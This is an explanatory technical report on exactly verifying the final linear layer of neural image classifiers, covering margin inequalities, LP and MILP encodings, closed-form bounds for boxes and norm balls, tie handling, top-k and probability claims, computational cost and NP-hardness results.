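# Exact verification of the linear classifier head in neural image classifiers

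## What the head computes and what a certificate claims

A neural image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as truck or ship. In most of these classifiers, the last step is a single linear layer, the head, which turns the numbers computed by the earlier layers into one score per class. Exact verification of the head either proves that the winning class stays the same over a whole region of these numbers or produces a point in the region where it changes. This takes little computation, but it covers only the head. Users care about images, so much of the subject is about relating results for the head to images.

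### The feature extractor and the head

Everything before the final linear layer is the feature extractor, also called the encoder or backbone. It maps an image to a feature vector *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d), a list of *d* numbers that is the head's only input. For each class, the head has a weight vector, with one weight per feature, and a bias, which is a single number. To compute the logit of a class, the head multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias.

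The predicted class is the one with the highest logit (the argmax of the logits). Many classifiers then apply a softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so it never changes the predicted class, and a proof about that class can leave softmax out.

The example here is ResNet18, a small convolutional network. In the implementation from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, an image passes through a stack of convolutions and ReLUs, an averaging step that leaves 512 numbers, and one linear layer, the head (*Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*). A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. PyTorch's *resnet18* documentation lists 11,689,512 parameters for the standard version with 1,000 classes. Each class needs 512 weights and a bias, so the head has 513,000 parameters and the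 extractor has the other 11.2 million or so. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses a ResNet18 with only 10 classes, whose head has 5,130 parameters.

*Embracing Diversity* (2024) describes most modern vision classifiers, not only ResNets, as a deep encoder followed by one vector and one bias per class. According to *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), standard vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, typically have a linear head too. The image experiments in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) separate the encoder from the head by removing the output layer from ResNet, transformer and ConvNeXt models, freezing what remains and training only a small new head.

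Papers differ on where the extractor ends and the head begins. Mangal and colleagues let the head include several fully connected layers, and *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) likewise describes the encoder as typically the convolutional layers. If there are ReLUs between the later layers, such a head is not linear, and the simple mathematics of a linear head no longer applies. In this report, the head is only the last linear layer, and any fully connected layers before it belong to the extractor.

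A head small enough to check by hand has two features and three classes:

| Class | Weights | Bias | Logit at *z* = (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0 | 8 + 2 + 0 = 10 |
| B | (1, 2) | 0 | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 1 | −4 + 2 + 1 = −1 |

Class A has the largest logit at (4, 2), so the head predicts A. If A is the class to certify, B and C are its rivals, and A's margin over each rival is A's logit minus the rival's. Here the margin is 2 over B and 11 over C. With ten classes there would be nine margins, and the head would predict A if the smallest were positive.

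A margin of exactly zero is a tie, and papers treat ties differently. Mangal and colleagues define a class as predicted only if it alone has the top score, but the constraints they give their solver also allow ties. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) counts a class as kept if it ties for first place. The strict definition, under which A wins only if it has a positive margin over every rival, is safer for a certificate.

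### Three different claims

It is easy to run together three statements about a classifier that need quite different evidence.

One claim is that the head classifies the single feature vector *z* = (4, 2) as A. We can check this by computing the three logits and seeing whether A's is the largest.

Another claim is about a feature region, a set *S* of feature vectors: the head gives A at every *z* in *S*. The region might be a box, which gives each feature its own lower and upper limit, or a polytope, a bounded region described by finitely many linear inequalities. Such regions normally contain infinitely many vectors, so it is impossible to evaluate the head at every one. Even if a million sampled vectors all give A, another vector in *S* might not. The head check proves or refutes the claim, and a proof is called a certificate for A over *S*.

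People usually want to prove a statement about images, namely that the classifier gives A for every image in some set *X*. *X* is often the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) calls a classifier locally robust at the photograph if its class stays constant over that set. The head check cannot establish this by itself, because the head's inputs are features that the extractor computes from the pixels.

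None of these claims implies that A is the right answer. If a classifier labels a ship as a plane, a certificate around that ship's feature vector proves that the head gives the same wrong label to every feature vector in the certified region.

### From a feature region to a set of images

The extractor maps an image *x* to a feature vector φ(*x*), and φ(*X*) is the set of feature vectors it produces from images in *X*. The predicted class depends on *x* only through φ(*x*), so the claim about *X* is true exactly when the head gives A for every vector in φ(*X*). Mangal and colleagues prove this equivalence for a wider family of properties than the predicted class.

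Unfortunately nobody can write φ(*X*) down in a usable form for a large network. What one can write down is some simpler region *S*, and the equivalence then splits into two weaker statements:

- If *S* contains every feature vector in φ(*X*), a certificate for A over *S* covers every image in *X*.
- If the head check over *S* fails at some vector *z*\*, the failure refutes the claim about *X* only if some image in *X* produces *z*\*.

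The proof of the first takes one line. Any image in *X* has its feature vector in φ(*X*), hence in *S*, and the head gives A everywhere in *S*. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) state this as a lemma in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. Their network, developed by Audi, outputs a waypoint and an orientation for a car to follow instead of a class, but the argument carries over unchanged because it only needs late layers that act on the output of early ones. They also remark that *S* could be the whole feature space, which certainly contains φ(*X*), but that this is far too conservative. In the small example, class B scores 10 and A scores 8 at (2, 4), so no certificate for A can cover the whole plane. A useful *S* must contain φ(*X*) but exclude vectors like (2, 4).

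A region that contains all of φ(*X*), and possibly more, is an over-approximation. If every vector in the region has the property being checked, so does every vector in φ(*X*). If some vector in the region lacks the property, φ(*X*) may still have it, and that vector is then a spurious counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains this for verifiers that over-approximate a network's outputs, and the same reasoning applies to features.

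The small example provides such a case. Suppose that for the images in *X* the first feature ranges from 2 to 6 and the second is always 2 less than the first. The resulting vectors include (4, 2). At any vector (*t*, *t* − 2) the logits are 3*t* − 2 for A, 3*t* − 4 for B and −1 for C, so A beats B by 2 and C by at least 5, and the claim about the images is true. In the tightest box around these vectors, the first feature ranges from 2 to 6 and the second from 0 to 4 independently, so the box contains (2, 4), where B wins. The head check over the box correctly fails, because the claim about the box is false. But no image in *X* produces (2, 4), so the failure neither proves nor disproves the claim about the images. The check would have passed over a region that preserved the relation between the two features.

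Each of ResNet18's 512 features is an average of ReLU outputs, so it is never negative. Any region that includes negative feature values therefore contains vectors that no image can produce.

Determining whether a given *z*\* is spurious means searching for an image in *X* that produces it, which requires the extractor, which the head check left out. Sometimes this search is impractical. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, checked linear heads over boxes in feature space for classifiers that screen text for harmful content, but they could not turn the failing vectors back into prompts. To show that the classifiers made real errors, they ran known harmful prompts through them and found several that scored too low. This is good evidence, but it comes from ordinary evaluation and does not need a verifier. They also state explicitly that their certificates guarantee nothing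 about the encoder.

One can either prove or assume that *S* contains φ(*X*). Cheng and colleagues discuss both. Analyzing the early layers can yield an *S* that provably contains every feature vector the inputs produce. Where that *S* is too coarse to prove anything, they build a region around the feature vectors of the training data and add a monitor that warns during operation when a new feature vector falls outside it. This region may miss vectors that real inputs produce, so the proof covers an input only if its feature vector falls inside. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) attaches the same condition to its guarantee.

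### Sound, complete, exact

A verifier is a program that takes a claim of this kind and returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true claim and refutes every false one.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A weaker definition of completeness requires only that every true claim get the answer "true". Szász and colleagues use this definition, and they point out that an ordinary search for misclassified inputs meets it if the search answers "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search certifies a false claim when misclassified inputs exist but it fails to find any.

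A check is exact for a region *S* if it is both sound and complete for claims about *S*, even if *S* is badly chosen. In the box example, the head check was exact for the box, and it correctly refuted a false claim about it. As a test of the claim about images, the same check is sound but not complete, because that claim was true and the check could not certify it.

Exactness in this sense also assumes real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound the network's output in real arithmetic and still fail to bound the output of the deployed program.

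### Why anyone checks the head alone

Mostly because the whole classifier is too hard. The difference shows in the kind of optimisation problem that each check leads to.

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the smallest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The margin of A over B is linear in the features, and a box or polytope is defined by linear constraints, so finding the smallest margin over such a region is an LP. Known algorithms solve any LP in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and good software routinely solves large ones.

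A ReLU is linear on either side of zero but has a kink at zero, so an exact description of it needs an extra variable, equal to 0 or 1, that records which side the input is on. Adding these variables turns a linear program into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. With *n* such variables there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and no known method avoids exponential time on every instance. The layer sizes in PyTorch's code imply that ResNet18 evaluates about 2.3 million ReLUs on one image of 224 by 224 pixels. A quick bounding pass can often show that a particular ReLU's input never crosses zero on the images in question, which removes the need for its variable, and Szász and colleagues list methods that use this to shrink the problem. Even so, De Palma and colleagues observe that modern verifiers routinely need time limits on large models, which makes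 them incomplete in practice even if they are complete in theory.

Another reason, besides size, is that some claims are very hard to state in pixels. Cheng and colleagues wanted to reason about every image in which the road bends sharply to the right, but nobody knows how to write that as constraints on pixel values. When they started instead from every possible combination of pixel values, they found counterexamples, but these were images without texture, so unlike anything a camera would record that experts rejected them. Layers close to the output have far fewer values, and those values relate more to the content of the scene, so a region there is easier to describe.

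An exact check of the ten-class ResNet18 head involves only 5,130 of the network's roughly 11.2 million parameters. The others affect the argument only through the choice of *S*.

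## Writing the predicted class as linear inequalities

The head predicts class *y* at a feature vector *z* when *y* has a positive margin over every rival, or a non-negative one if ties count in *y*'s favour. If *w*_y and *b*_y are the weights and bias of *y*, and *w*_j and *b*_j those of a rival *j*, the condition is

```
(w_y − w_j)·z + b_y − b_j ≥ 0     for every rival j
```

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the products". With C classes there are C − 1 such inequalities. For the ten-class ResNet18 head, Mangal and colleagues write nine, each over 512 features.

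In the two-feature example, A's weights minus B's are (1, −1), and A's minus C's are (3, 0) with a bias difference of −1. So the head predicts A where *z*₁ − *z*₂ ≥ 0 and 3*z*₁ − 1 ≥ 0. This region is a wedge below the line *z*₁ = *z*₂ and to the right of *z*₁ = 1/3. It has no right-hand edge, so it is an unbounded polyhedron, not a polytope. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the region of any one class under a linear classifier as a convex polyhedron. A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

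The vectors where A loses do not form such a region. A loses where *z*₁ < *z*₂ or where *z*₁ < 1/3. Each condition describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the losing set is the union of the two. B wins at (5, 6) and C wins at (0, −5), but A wins halfway between them, at (2.5, 0.5). The losing set is therefore not convex, and a single LP, which can only search a convex set, cannot cover every way for A to lose. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) give the same reason for using integer variables in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, where they write that the maximum "requires a disjunction of half-spaces" (an "or" of half-spaces).

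The difficulty disappears when the predicted class is the premise of the claim instead of its conclusion. Mangal and colleagues check statements such as "if the head predicts truck, the features match the concept *wheels* more strongly than *ears*". A counterexample must satisfy all nine truck inequalities and violate the conclusion. Since all these conditions must hold together, a single LP can determine whether a counterexample exists.

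### One linear program per rival, or one problem with selectors

Suppose the feature region *S* is a polytope, written as *Gz* ≤ *h* with one row of *G* and one entry of *h* per inequality. A box is the special case in which each row limits a single feature. For each rival *j*, solve

```
minimise     (w_y − w_j)·z + b_y − b_j
subject to   G z ≤ h
```

*S* is closed and bounded, so if it is not empty, each rival's margin has a minimum over *S*, attained at some vector *z*\*. If this minimum is positive for every rival, the head predicts *y* throughout *S*. If it is negative for some rival, that rival's *z*\* is a counterexample, and computing the logits there confirms it. The minimum may occur at a different vector for each rival, but this does not affect the certificate, which only requires every margin to be positive throughout *S*.

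The LP for rival B gives a minimum margin of −2 over the previous section's box (2 ≤ *z*₁ ≤ 6, 0 ≤ *z*₂ ≤ 4), reached at (2, 4), so A is not certified. The images in that section also satisfied *z*₁ − *z*₂ = 2. Adding this constraint makes both minimum margins positive, and the same procedure then certifies A.

If no vector satisfies the inequalities that define the region *S*, any claim about all vectors in *S* is vacuously true and the certificate is worthless. LP solvers return "infeasible" in this case, and a careful implementation treats that as an error in the region instead of a success.

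The alternative is to put all the rivals into one MILP. Give each rival a selector *a*_j, a variable equal to 0 or 1, and ask a solver for values that satisfy

```
G z ≤ h
(w_y − w_j)·z + b_y − b_j ≤ M_j (1 − a_j)     for every rival j
sum of all a_j = 1
```

Exactly one selector equals 1. For that rival the right-hand side is zero, so *y* cannot score higher than that rival. For the others the right-hand side is the big-M constant *M*_j, which should be large enough that the inequality always holds. A safe value is the largest margin over a box that contains *S*. To compute it, each weight difference is multiplied by the feature's upper limit if the difference is positive and by its lower limit if it is negative, and the products are added to the bias difference.

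If each feature can move at most 1.2 from (4, 2), the resulting box has *z*₁ between 2.8 and 5.2 and *z*₂ between 0.8 and 3.2. The largest margin over B is 5.2 − 0.8 = 4.4, and the largest over C is 3 × 5.2 − 1 = 14.6. The constraints become *z*₁ − *z*₂ ≤ 4.4(1 − *a*_B) and 3*z*₁ − 1 ≤ 14.6(1 − *a*_C). Selecting C would require *z*₁ ≤ 1/3, which no point in the box satisfies. Selecting B requires *z*₁ ≤ *z*₂, which is possible in the box, for example at (2.8, 3.2).

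A constant that is too small makes the check unsound. With 5 in place of 14.6, selecting B would still impose 3*z*₁ − 1 ≤ 5, or *z*₁ ≤ 2, which excludes the whole box. The solver would find no solution, and the user would wrongly conclude that A is safe. A constant that is too large keeps the answer correct in exact arithmetic but slows the search, because solvers begin by letting the selectors take fractional values and the large constant makes this relaxed problem nearly uninformative.

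For one convex region, the MILP has little advantage over separate LPs, because fixing the selectors leaves the solver with the LPs above. The encoding is useful when the problem already has binary variables, for instance because *S* is a union of several polytopes or because the problem includes the ReLUs of earlier layers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses a similar encoding to verify whole networks. It adds a variable *t* for the highest rival logit and requires *t* to be at least every rival's logit and at most the selected rival's logit, with big-M constants computed from the logits' bounds. The paper proves that these constraints force *t* to equal the maximum.

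They also discard some rivals beforehand. If the upper bound on one rival's logit is no higher than the lower bound on another's, the first can never be the only rival with the highest logit, so they remove its selector. In the box of radius 1.2, C's logit never exceeds 1.4 and B's never falls below 4.4, so only B needs checking. Across five classifiers of handwritten digits, the average number of labels Tjeng and colleagues could eliminate ranged from 0 to 6.87, depending on the network.

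### Closed formulas for boxes and balls

For a box there is no need to run an LP solver. Write *v* for the weight difference *w*_y − *w*_j and *c* for the bias difference *b*_y − *b*_j, and let feature *i* range from *l*_i to *u*_i. The smallest margin is

```
c  +  sum of v_i l_i over features with v_i > 0
   +  sum of v_i u_i over features with v_i < 0
```

The margin is *c* plus one term *v*_i *z*_i per feature. This term is at least *v*_i *l*_i if *v*_i is positive and at least *v*_i *u*_i if *v*_i is negative. If *v*_i is zero, the feature has no effect. The margin is therefore never smaller than the formula's value. It equals that value at the corner of the box where every feature is at its chosen limit, so the formula gives the true minimum. If the minimum is negative, this corner is a counterexample.

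The second half of the proof requires the features to vary independently. Tjeng and colleagues similarly justify using plain interval arithmetic on a network's first layer, where it is provably optimal because the pixels vary independently. A polytope that constrains features jointly may not contain the corner. Applying the formula to the smallest box around such a polytope still gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but a negative bound no longer disproves the property being verified.

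An equivalent form is the margin at the box's centre minus the sum, over all features *i*, of |*v*_i| times the half-width of feature *i*. If all half-widths equal *r*, the amount subtracted is *r* times the sum of the |*v*_i|.

This is one case of a formula for balls. The *p*-norm of a vector is (|*x*₁|^p + … + |*x*_d|^p)^(1/p), which is the ordinary Euclidean length for *p* = 2, the sum of absolute values for *p* = 1 and, in the limit *p* = ∞, the largest absolute value. Let *S* contain every *z* within distance ε of a centre *z*₀ in the *p*-norm. The smallest margin over *S* is

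```
(margin at z₀)  −  ε × (q-norm of v),     where 1/p + 1/q = 1
```

The *q*-norm here is the dual norm of the *p*-norm, so the *q*-norm of *v* is the largest value of *v*·*u* over all *u* with *p*-norm at most 1. Every *z* in the ball equals *z*₀ + ε*u* for some such *u*, and its margin is the margin at *z*₀ plus ε *v*·*u*. Since −*u* is in the unit ball whenever *u* is, the smallest value of *v*·*u* is minus the *q*-norm of *v*. Some *u* attains this minimum because the unit ball is closed and bounded, so this formula is exact as well.

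*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) applies this argument to balls of images. It encloses the network between two linear functions and then minimises or maximises those in closed form, so its result is only as tight as the enclosure. The margin at the head is already linear, so it loses no tightness.

For A against B in the running example, *v* = (1, −1) and the margin at (4, 2) is 2:

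| Distance used for the ball | Dual norm of (1, −1) | Smallest margin at radius *r* | Radius at which B ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any feature (*p* = ∞) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 − 2*r* | 1 |
| Euclidean (*p* = 2) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 − 1.41*r* | 1.41 |
| Sum of the changes (*p* = 1) | 1 | 2 − *r* | 2 |

The last column is the margin divided by the dual norm. The smallest such ratio over all rivals is the exact distance from *z*₀ to the nearest change of class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive this distance and the nearest boundary point, here (3, 3), for the Euclidean norm, then extend the derivation to other norms. For C the ratio is 11/3 in all three rows, so B is the nearer rival. The check has to cover every rival because the runner-up at *z*₀ need not be the nearest one. For example, a rival that trails by 3 with a dual norm of 3 is 1 away, which is closer than a rival that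 trails by 2 with a dual norm of 1 and is 2 away.

*DeepFool* attacks whole networks by repeatedly replacing the network with a linear approximation and stepping to the approximation's nearest boundary. *DeepFool* notes that this method may miss the smallest perturbation, but for a linear head the first step is already exact.

The Euclidean case has no equivalent LP because a finite list of linear constraints cannot describe a Euclidean ball. Lazarus and Kochenderfer note that only *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞ produce linear constraints. ResNet18's features are never negative, so a user may want to remove the part of the region with negative entries. The ball formula then gives only a lower bound, because the remaining region is no longer a ball. The box formula stays exact, since cutting a box at zero leaves a smaller box.

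### Subtracting before bounding

All these formulas bound the difference between two logits. A more obvious test bounds each logit separately and checks whether the lowest value for *y* exceeds the highest value for every rival. *Fastened CROWN* (2019), a paper on certificates for whole networks, describes robustness checking this way. The test is sound, but it can fail to prove true claims even when each logit's range is exact.

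If each feature in the example moves by at most 0.5 from (4, 2), *z*₁ lies between 3.5 and 4.5 and *z*₂ between 1.5 and 2.5. A's logit, 2*z*₁ + *z*₂, ranges from 8.5 to 11.5, and B's, *z*₁ + 2*z*₂, ranges from 6.5 to 9.5. These ranges overlap, so the separate test cannot certify A. But A's logit is 8.5 only at (3.5, 1.5) and B's is 9.5 only at (4.5, 2.5), so the two values never occur together. A's margin over B is *z*₁ − *z*₂, which has a minimum of 1 at (3.5, 2.5). A's smallest margin over C is 3 × 3.5 − 1 = 9.5. Both minimum margins are positive, so A is certified.

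At radius 1.2, A's smallest margin over B is 2.8 − 3.2 = −0.4. The corner (2.8, 3.2) gives A a logit of 8.8 and B a logit of 9.2, so this time the check fails because A is not the predicted class at that point.

In a box of radius *r*, bounding the logits separately reduces the guaranteed margin by *r* times the sum of the absolute weights of both classes. Subtracting first reduces it by *r* times the sum of the absolute weight differences. For A and B these sums are 6 and 2, so the separate test stops certifying the class at radius 1/3 and the exact test at radius 1. Subtracting first is never worse, because |*a* − *b*| is at most |*a*| + |*b*|. The two tests agree only when no feature has nonzero weights of the same sign for both classes.

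The gap can also be arbitrarily large. Adding (10, 10) to the weight vectors of all three classes shifts their logits by the same amount as each other at any given *z*, so the margins, predictions and softmax probabilities don't change. But A's range at radius 0.5 widens from 3 to 23, because the separate test depends on a part of the weights that doesn't affect the classifier's predictions or probabilities.

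Merging the subtraction into the last layer before computing bounds comes from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018). Interval bound propagation passes a box through a network layer by layer, and each layer can add slack. Gowal and colleagues stop at the features, combine the final weights with the class difference they want to bound, and bound the result in one step. They call this eliding the last layer and list it among the improvements that distinguish their method from earlier interval training. Weight differences had appeared before, for example in *DeepFool*, whose distance formula uses them to find attacks. Eliding the last layer removes only the slack that the head would have added and does not tighten the box of features.

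### What folds into the head

If the layer directly before the head is affine, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the two can be merged into a single linear head. The layer maps its input *x* to the features *z* = *Px* + *q*, and the head computes the logits *Wz* + *b*, which equal (*WP*)*x* + (*Wq* + *b*). Everything above applies to this merged head, with *x* as its input.

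Average pooling is affine, so it can be folded into the linear head. On a 224 by 224 image, ResNet18's last convolutional stage outputs 512 channels with 7 × 7 = 49 positions each, and pooling averages each channel. The folded head therefore has 25,088 inputs, and each weight is the original weight divided by 49. If the region is a box, the check gives the same answer before and after pooling, because the averages of independent intervals are themselves independent intervals. Folding helps when the region links positions to each other. For example, a region may allow changes in at most four of the 49 positions, which must be the same in every channel. A box over the pooled features cannot express that constraint.

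Batch normalisation rescales each feature using a mean and a variance. During training these come from the current batch of images, but at evaluation time they are stored constants, so the layer is affine, as Tjeng and colleagues and Lazarus and Kochenderfer point out. Folding the layer into the head multiplies each head weight by the layer's scale for that feature and adjusts the bias. A negative scale flips the sign of the weight, which changes the corner of the box where the minimum occurs. ResNet18's batch normalisation layers do not fold into its head because a ReLU always comes between them.

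Some classifiers score each class by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can classify an image by comparing its features *z* with a fixed text vector *t*_j for each class. The score *z*·*t*_j / (‖*z*‖ ‖*t*_j‖), where the double bars denote Euclidean length, is not linear in *z*. When two classes are compared, however, both scores contain the same positive factor 1/‖*z*‖, and multiplying by ‖*z*‖ removes it:

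```
z·(t_y/‖t_y‖ − t_j/‖t_j‖) ≥ 0
```

So for any nonzero *z*, CLIP's classifier is equivalent to a linear head with zero biases and the class vectors, scaled to length 1, as weights. Because the length of *z* cancels, Mangal and colleagues can compare concepts with a linear solver.

Removing ‖*z*‖ from a comparison of two cosines preserves only the sign of their difference. Mangal and colleagues also report how badly each specification fails, measured as the largest violation the solver can find after removing ‖*z*‖. This violation is the difference in cosines multiplied by ‖*z*‖, so it may be large because the feature vector is long, even if the cosines are close. Likewise, the claim that one cosine exceeds another by at least 0.1 is not linear in *z*, because multiplying by ‖*z*‖ leaves the term 0.1‖*z*‖.

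Attention pooling cannot be folded into the linear head. Like average pooling, it takes a weighted average over positions, but it computes the weights from the features through a softmax, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it. The pooling is therefore part of the extractor, and the feature region has to describe the pooled vector.

### Ties

In the running example with radius exactly 1, the smallest margin of A over B is 0. It occurs at (3, 3), where both logits are 9. This tie is a counterexample under the strict definition, but the claim is true under the lenient one, which allows A to tie for the highest logit.

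Tjeng and colleagues count an input as a counterexample only if a rival logit is strictly higher than the correct class's logit, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count a tie as a successful attack. Lazarus and Kochenderfer require the correct class to score strictly higher than every other class. The verifiers that De Palma and colleagues describe certify only when their lower bound on the smallest margin is strictly positive.

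LP and MILP solvers accept ≤ and ≥ but not < or >. The selector encoding above therefore searches for a vector where *y* loses *or ties*, which suits the strict definition. Under the lenient definition, the vector it finds may be only a tie, which is not a refutation. Minimising the margin avoids this ambiguity because the user can compare the result with zero using either > or ≥. If a program resolves ties by choosing the first class in its list, *y* must strictly beat the rivals listed before it but may tie with those after it. Rounding errors make margins very close to zero unreliable, so a safe implementation requires a margin slightly above zero.

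### Top-k claims, groups of classes and probabilities

Some users only care whether the right class is among the *k* highest, often with *k* = 5. This claim fails if at least *k* rivals beat *y* at the same *z*. The selector encoding needs only one change, which is that the selectors must add up to *k* instead of 1. Using separate LPs would require one for every set of *k* rivals. With *k* = 5, that is 126 LPs for ten classes and about 8.2 trillion for 1,000 classes.

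A test that takes less computation is often enough. It counts the rivals for which the smallest margin, computed as before, is zero or negative. If there are fewer than *k*, then *y* stays in the top *k* throughout the region. The converse does not hold, because one rival might overtake *y* only when some feature is high and another only when it is low. Both smallest margins are then negative, but *y* never drops below second place.

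A different claim is that the *set* of the top *k* classes stays the same, in any order. This is easier to verify because it requires every class in the set to beat every class outside it. These conditions are joined by "and", so each pair can be checked separately. For the top five of 1,000 classes over a box, this means evaluating 5 × 995 = 4,975 closed formulas.

We can also check whether the prediction stays within a group of classes, such as "truck or car". A counterexample is a *z* at which some class outside the group scores at least as high as every class in the group. Searching for one takes one LP per outside class, with one constraint per group member. The box formula no longer suffices, because increasing a feature may help satisfy one constraint but make another harder to satisfy.

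A threshold on the softmax probability is harder. Softmax leaves the winning class unchanged, but a system that acts only when the probability of *y* is at least, say, 0.9 depends on the actual value, which is

```
1 / (1 + sum over rivals j of exp(−m_j))
```

where *m*_j is the margin over rival *j*. With two classes there is only one margin, and the threshold is equivalent to *m* ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which is linear. With more classes the threshold restricts a sum of exponentials. Finding the lowest probability means maximising this sum, which is a convex function, over the region, and an LP cannot do that.

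Inserting the smallest margin for every rival into the formula still gives a valid lower bound on the probability. At radius 0.5 in the example, these margins are 1 and 9.5, and the bound is 0.73. The bound is exact here because both minima occur at (3.5, 2.5). In general the minima occur at different vectors, and the true minimum probability is higher than the bound. The smallest margins can also refute the claim. For a threshold of 0.9, one margin below 2.2 is enough, because that rival alone keeps the probability under 0.9. With ten classes, the claim holds if all nine margins are at least 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.4. With 1,000 classes, the margin that guarantees the claim rises to about 9.1, but any margin below 2.2 still refutes it.

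## How the cost grows with classes and features

Checking one rival class over a box with the closed formula takes one multiplication and one addition (a multiply-add) per feature. With *d* features, checking all C − 1 rivals takes about (C − 1)·*d* multiply-adds, plus as many subtractions to compute the weight differences.

| Classes | Features | Multiply-adds per box check | Head weights in single precision | All pairwise weight differences |
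|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 4,608 | 20 KB | 92 KB |
| 1,000 | 512 | 511,488 | 2 MB | 1.0 GB |
| 1,000 | 2,048 | 2,045,952 | 8.2 MB | 4.1 GB |

Computing the logits of a single feature vector takes C·*d* multiply-adds, so checking a whole box takes about as much computation as running the head once.

The last column grows with the square of the number of classes, even though it counts each pair only once (A minus B is B minus A with the sign flipped). The program doesn't need to store every pair, because a check uses only the differences between the predicted class and its rivals. Those differences take 8.2 MB in the largest case, or 8 KB if the program forms them one rival at a time. When there are many images to check, grouping them by predicted class lets the program form each set of differences only once.

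For balls, a program can also compute the dual norm of the weight difference once per pair of classes and store it, because the norm does not depend on the ball's centre. For 1,000 classes, that is 499,500 numbers, or 2 MB. Each later check then needs only the logits at the centre and one comparison per rival class. The same method works for boxes in which every feature has the same half-width, but not for other boxes, because each feature's term in the sum is multiplied by its own half-width.

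### Polytopes

The check over a polytope requires solving C − 1 LPs, each with *d* variables and one constraint per row of *G*. The ten-class ResNet18 head requires nine LPs in 512 variables, and the largest head in the table requires 999 LPs in 2,048 variables. The LPs differ only in their objectives, so a solver can test once whether the region is empty and start each later LP from the previous solution, which still satisfies all the constraints.

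Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm solves an LP in a number of arithmetic operations that grows at worst as *n*^3.5 × *L*, where *n* is the number of variables and *L* is the number of bits needed to write the problem down. Doubling *n* multiplies *n*^3.5 by about 11. The number of classes only determines how many LPs there are, so the running time of the whole check is polynomial in the number of classes, features and constraints.

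The number of constraints can affect the cost more than the number of classes. A box over 512 features has 1,024 constraints. Bounding the difference between every two features from above and below adds another 261,632, or about 4.2 million with 2,048 features.

### Where the hardness enters

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.

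Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, claimed that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the claim but found flaws in both halves of its proof.

Proving NP-completeness requires showing that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the short proof, but did not show that some counterexample can be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list recording which side of zero each ReLU's input is on. Given the list, linear constraints can replace every ReLU, and the problem becomes an LP. With *N* ReLUs there are up to 2^N lists, but if *N* stays below a fixed limit, trying them all takes polynomial time.

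The second half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as some known NP-complete problem, in this case the logic puzzle 3SAT. A 3SAT puzzle has *n* true-or-false variables and *m* clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "the first variable is true, or the fourth is false, or the fifth is true". The task is to find values for the variables that satisfy all the clauses at once. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction must prevent an input from being 0.5, halfway between false (0) and true (1). The component that Katz and colleagues built for this doesn't exclude any value between 0 and 1, because its output is in the permitted range for all of them.

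Sälzer and Lange's replacement uses two ReLUs to compute |*x* − ½|. For *x* between 0 and 1, this reaches ½ only at the two ends. They add one ReLU per clause, and the network outputs

```
sum over variables of |x_i − ½|
   −  sum over clauses of max(0, 1 − s)
```

where *s* adds up the clause's three statements, counting *x*_i for "variable *i* is true" and 1 − *x*_i for "variable *i* is false". The output never exceeds *n*/2. It equals *n*/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so anyone who can tell whether the network reaches *n*/2 over the box can solve the puzzle. The network has a single hidden layer of 2*n* + *m* ReLUs.

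It is easy to turn this into a classifier. Give class *y* the constant logit *n*/2 and let the network's output be the logit of its only rival. The rival ties with *y* somewhere in the box exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So under the strict definition of a win, two classes and one hidden layer are enough to make verification hard. (Strictly speaking, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Certification answers the opposite question, and any program that settles one settles the other.)

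The last layer of this classifier is still linear and easy to check over a polytope. However, as the inputs range over the box, the values after the ReLUs occupy up to 2^N polytopes, one for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, and the union of these is generally not convex. Each polytope needs only C − 1 LPs, but there may be far too many polytopes to check. Replacing the union with one polytope that contains it reduces the total to C − 1 LPs, though it can produce spurious counterexamples.

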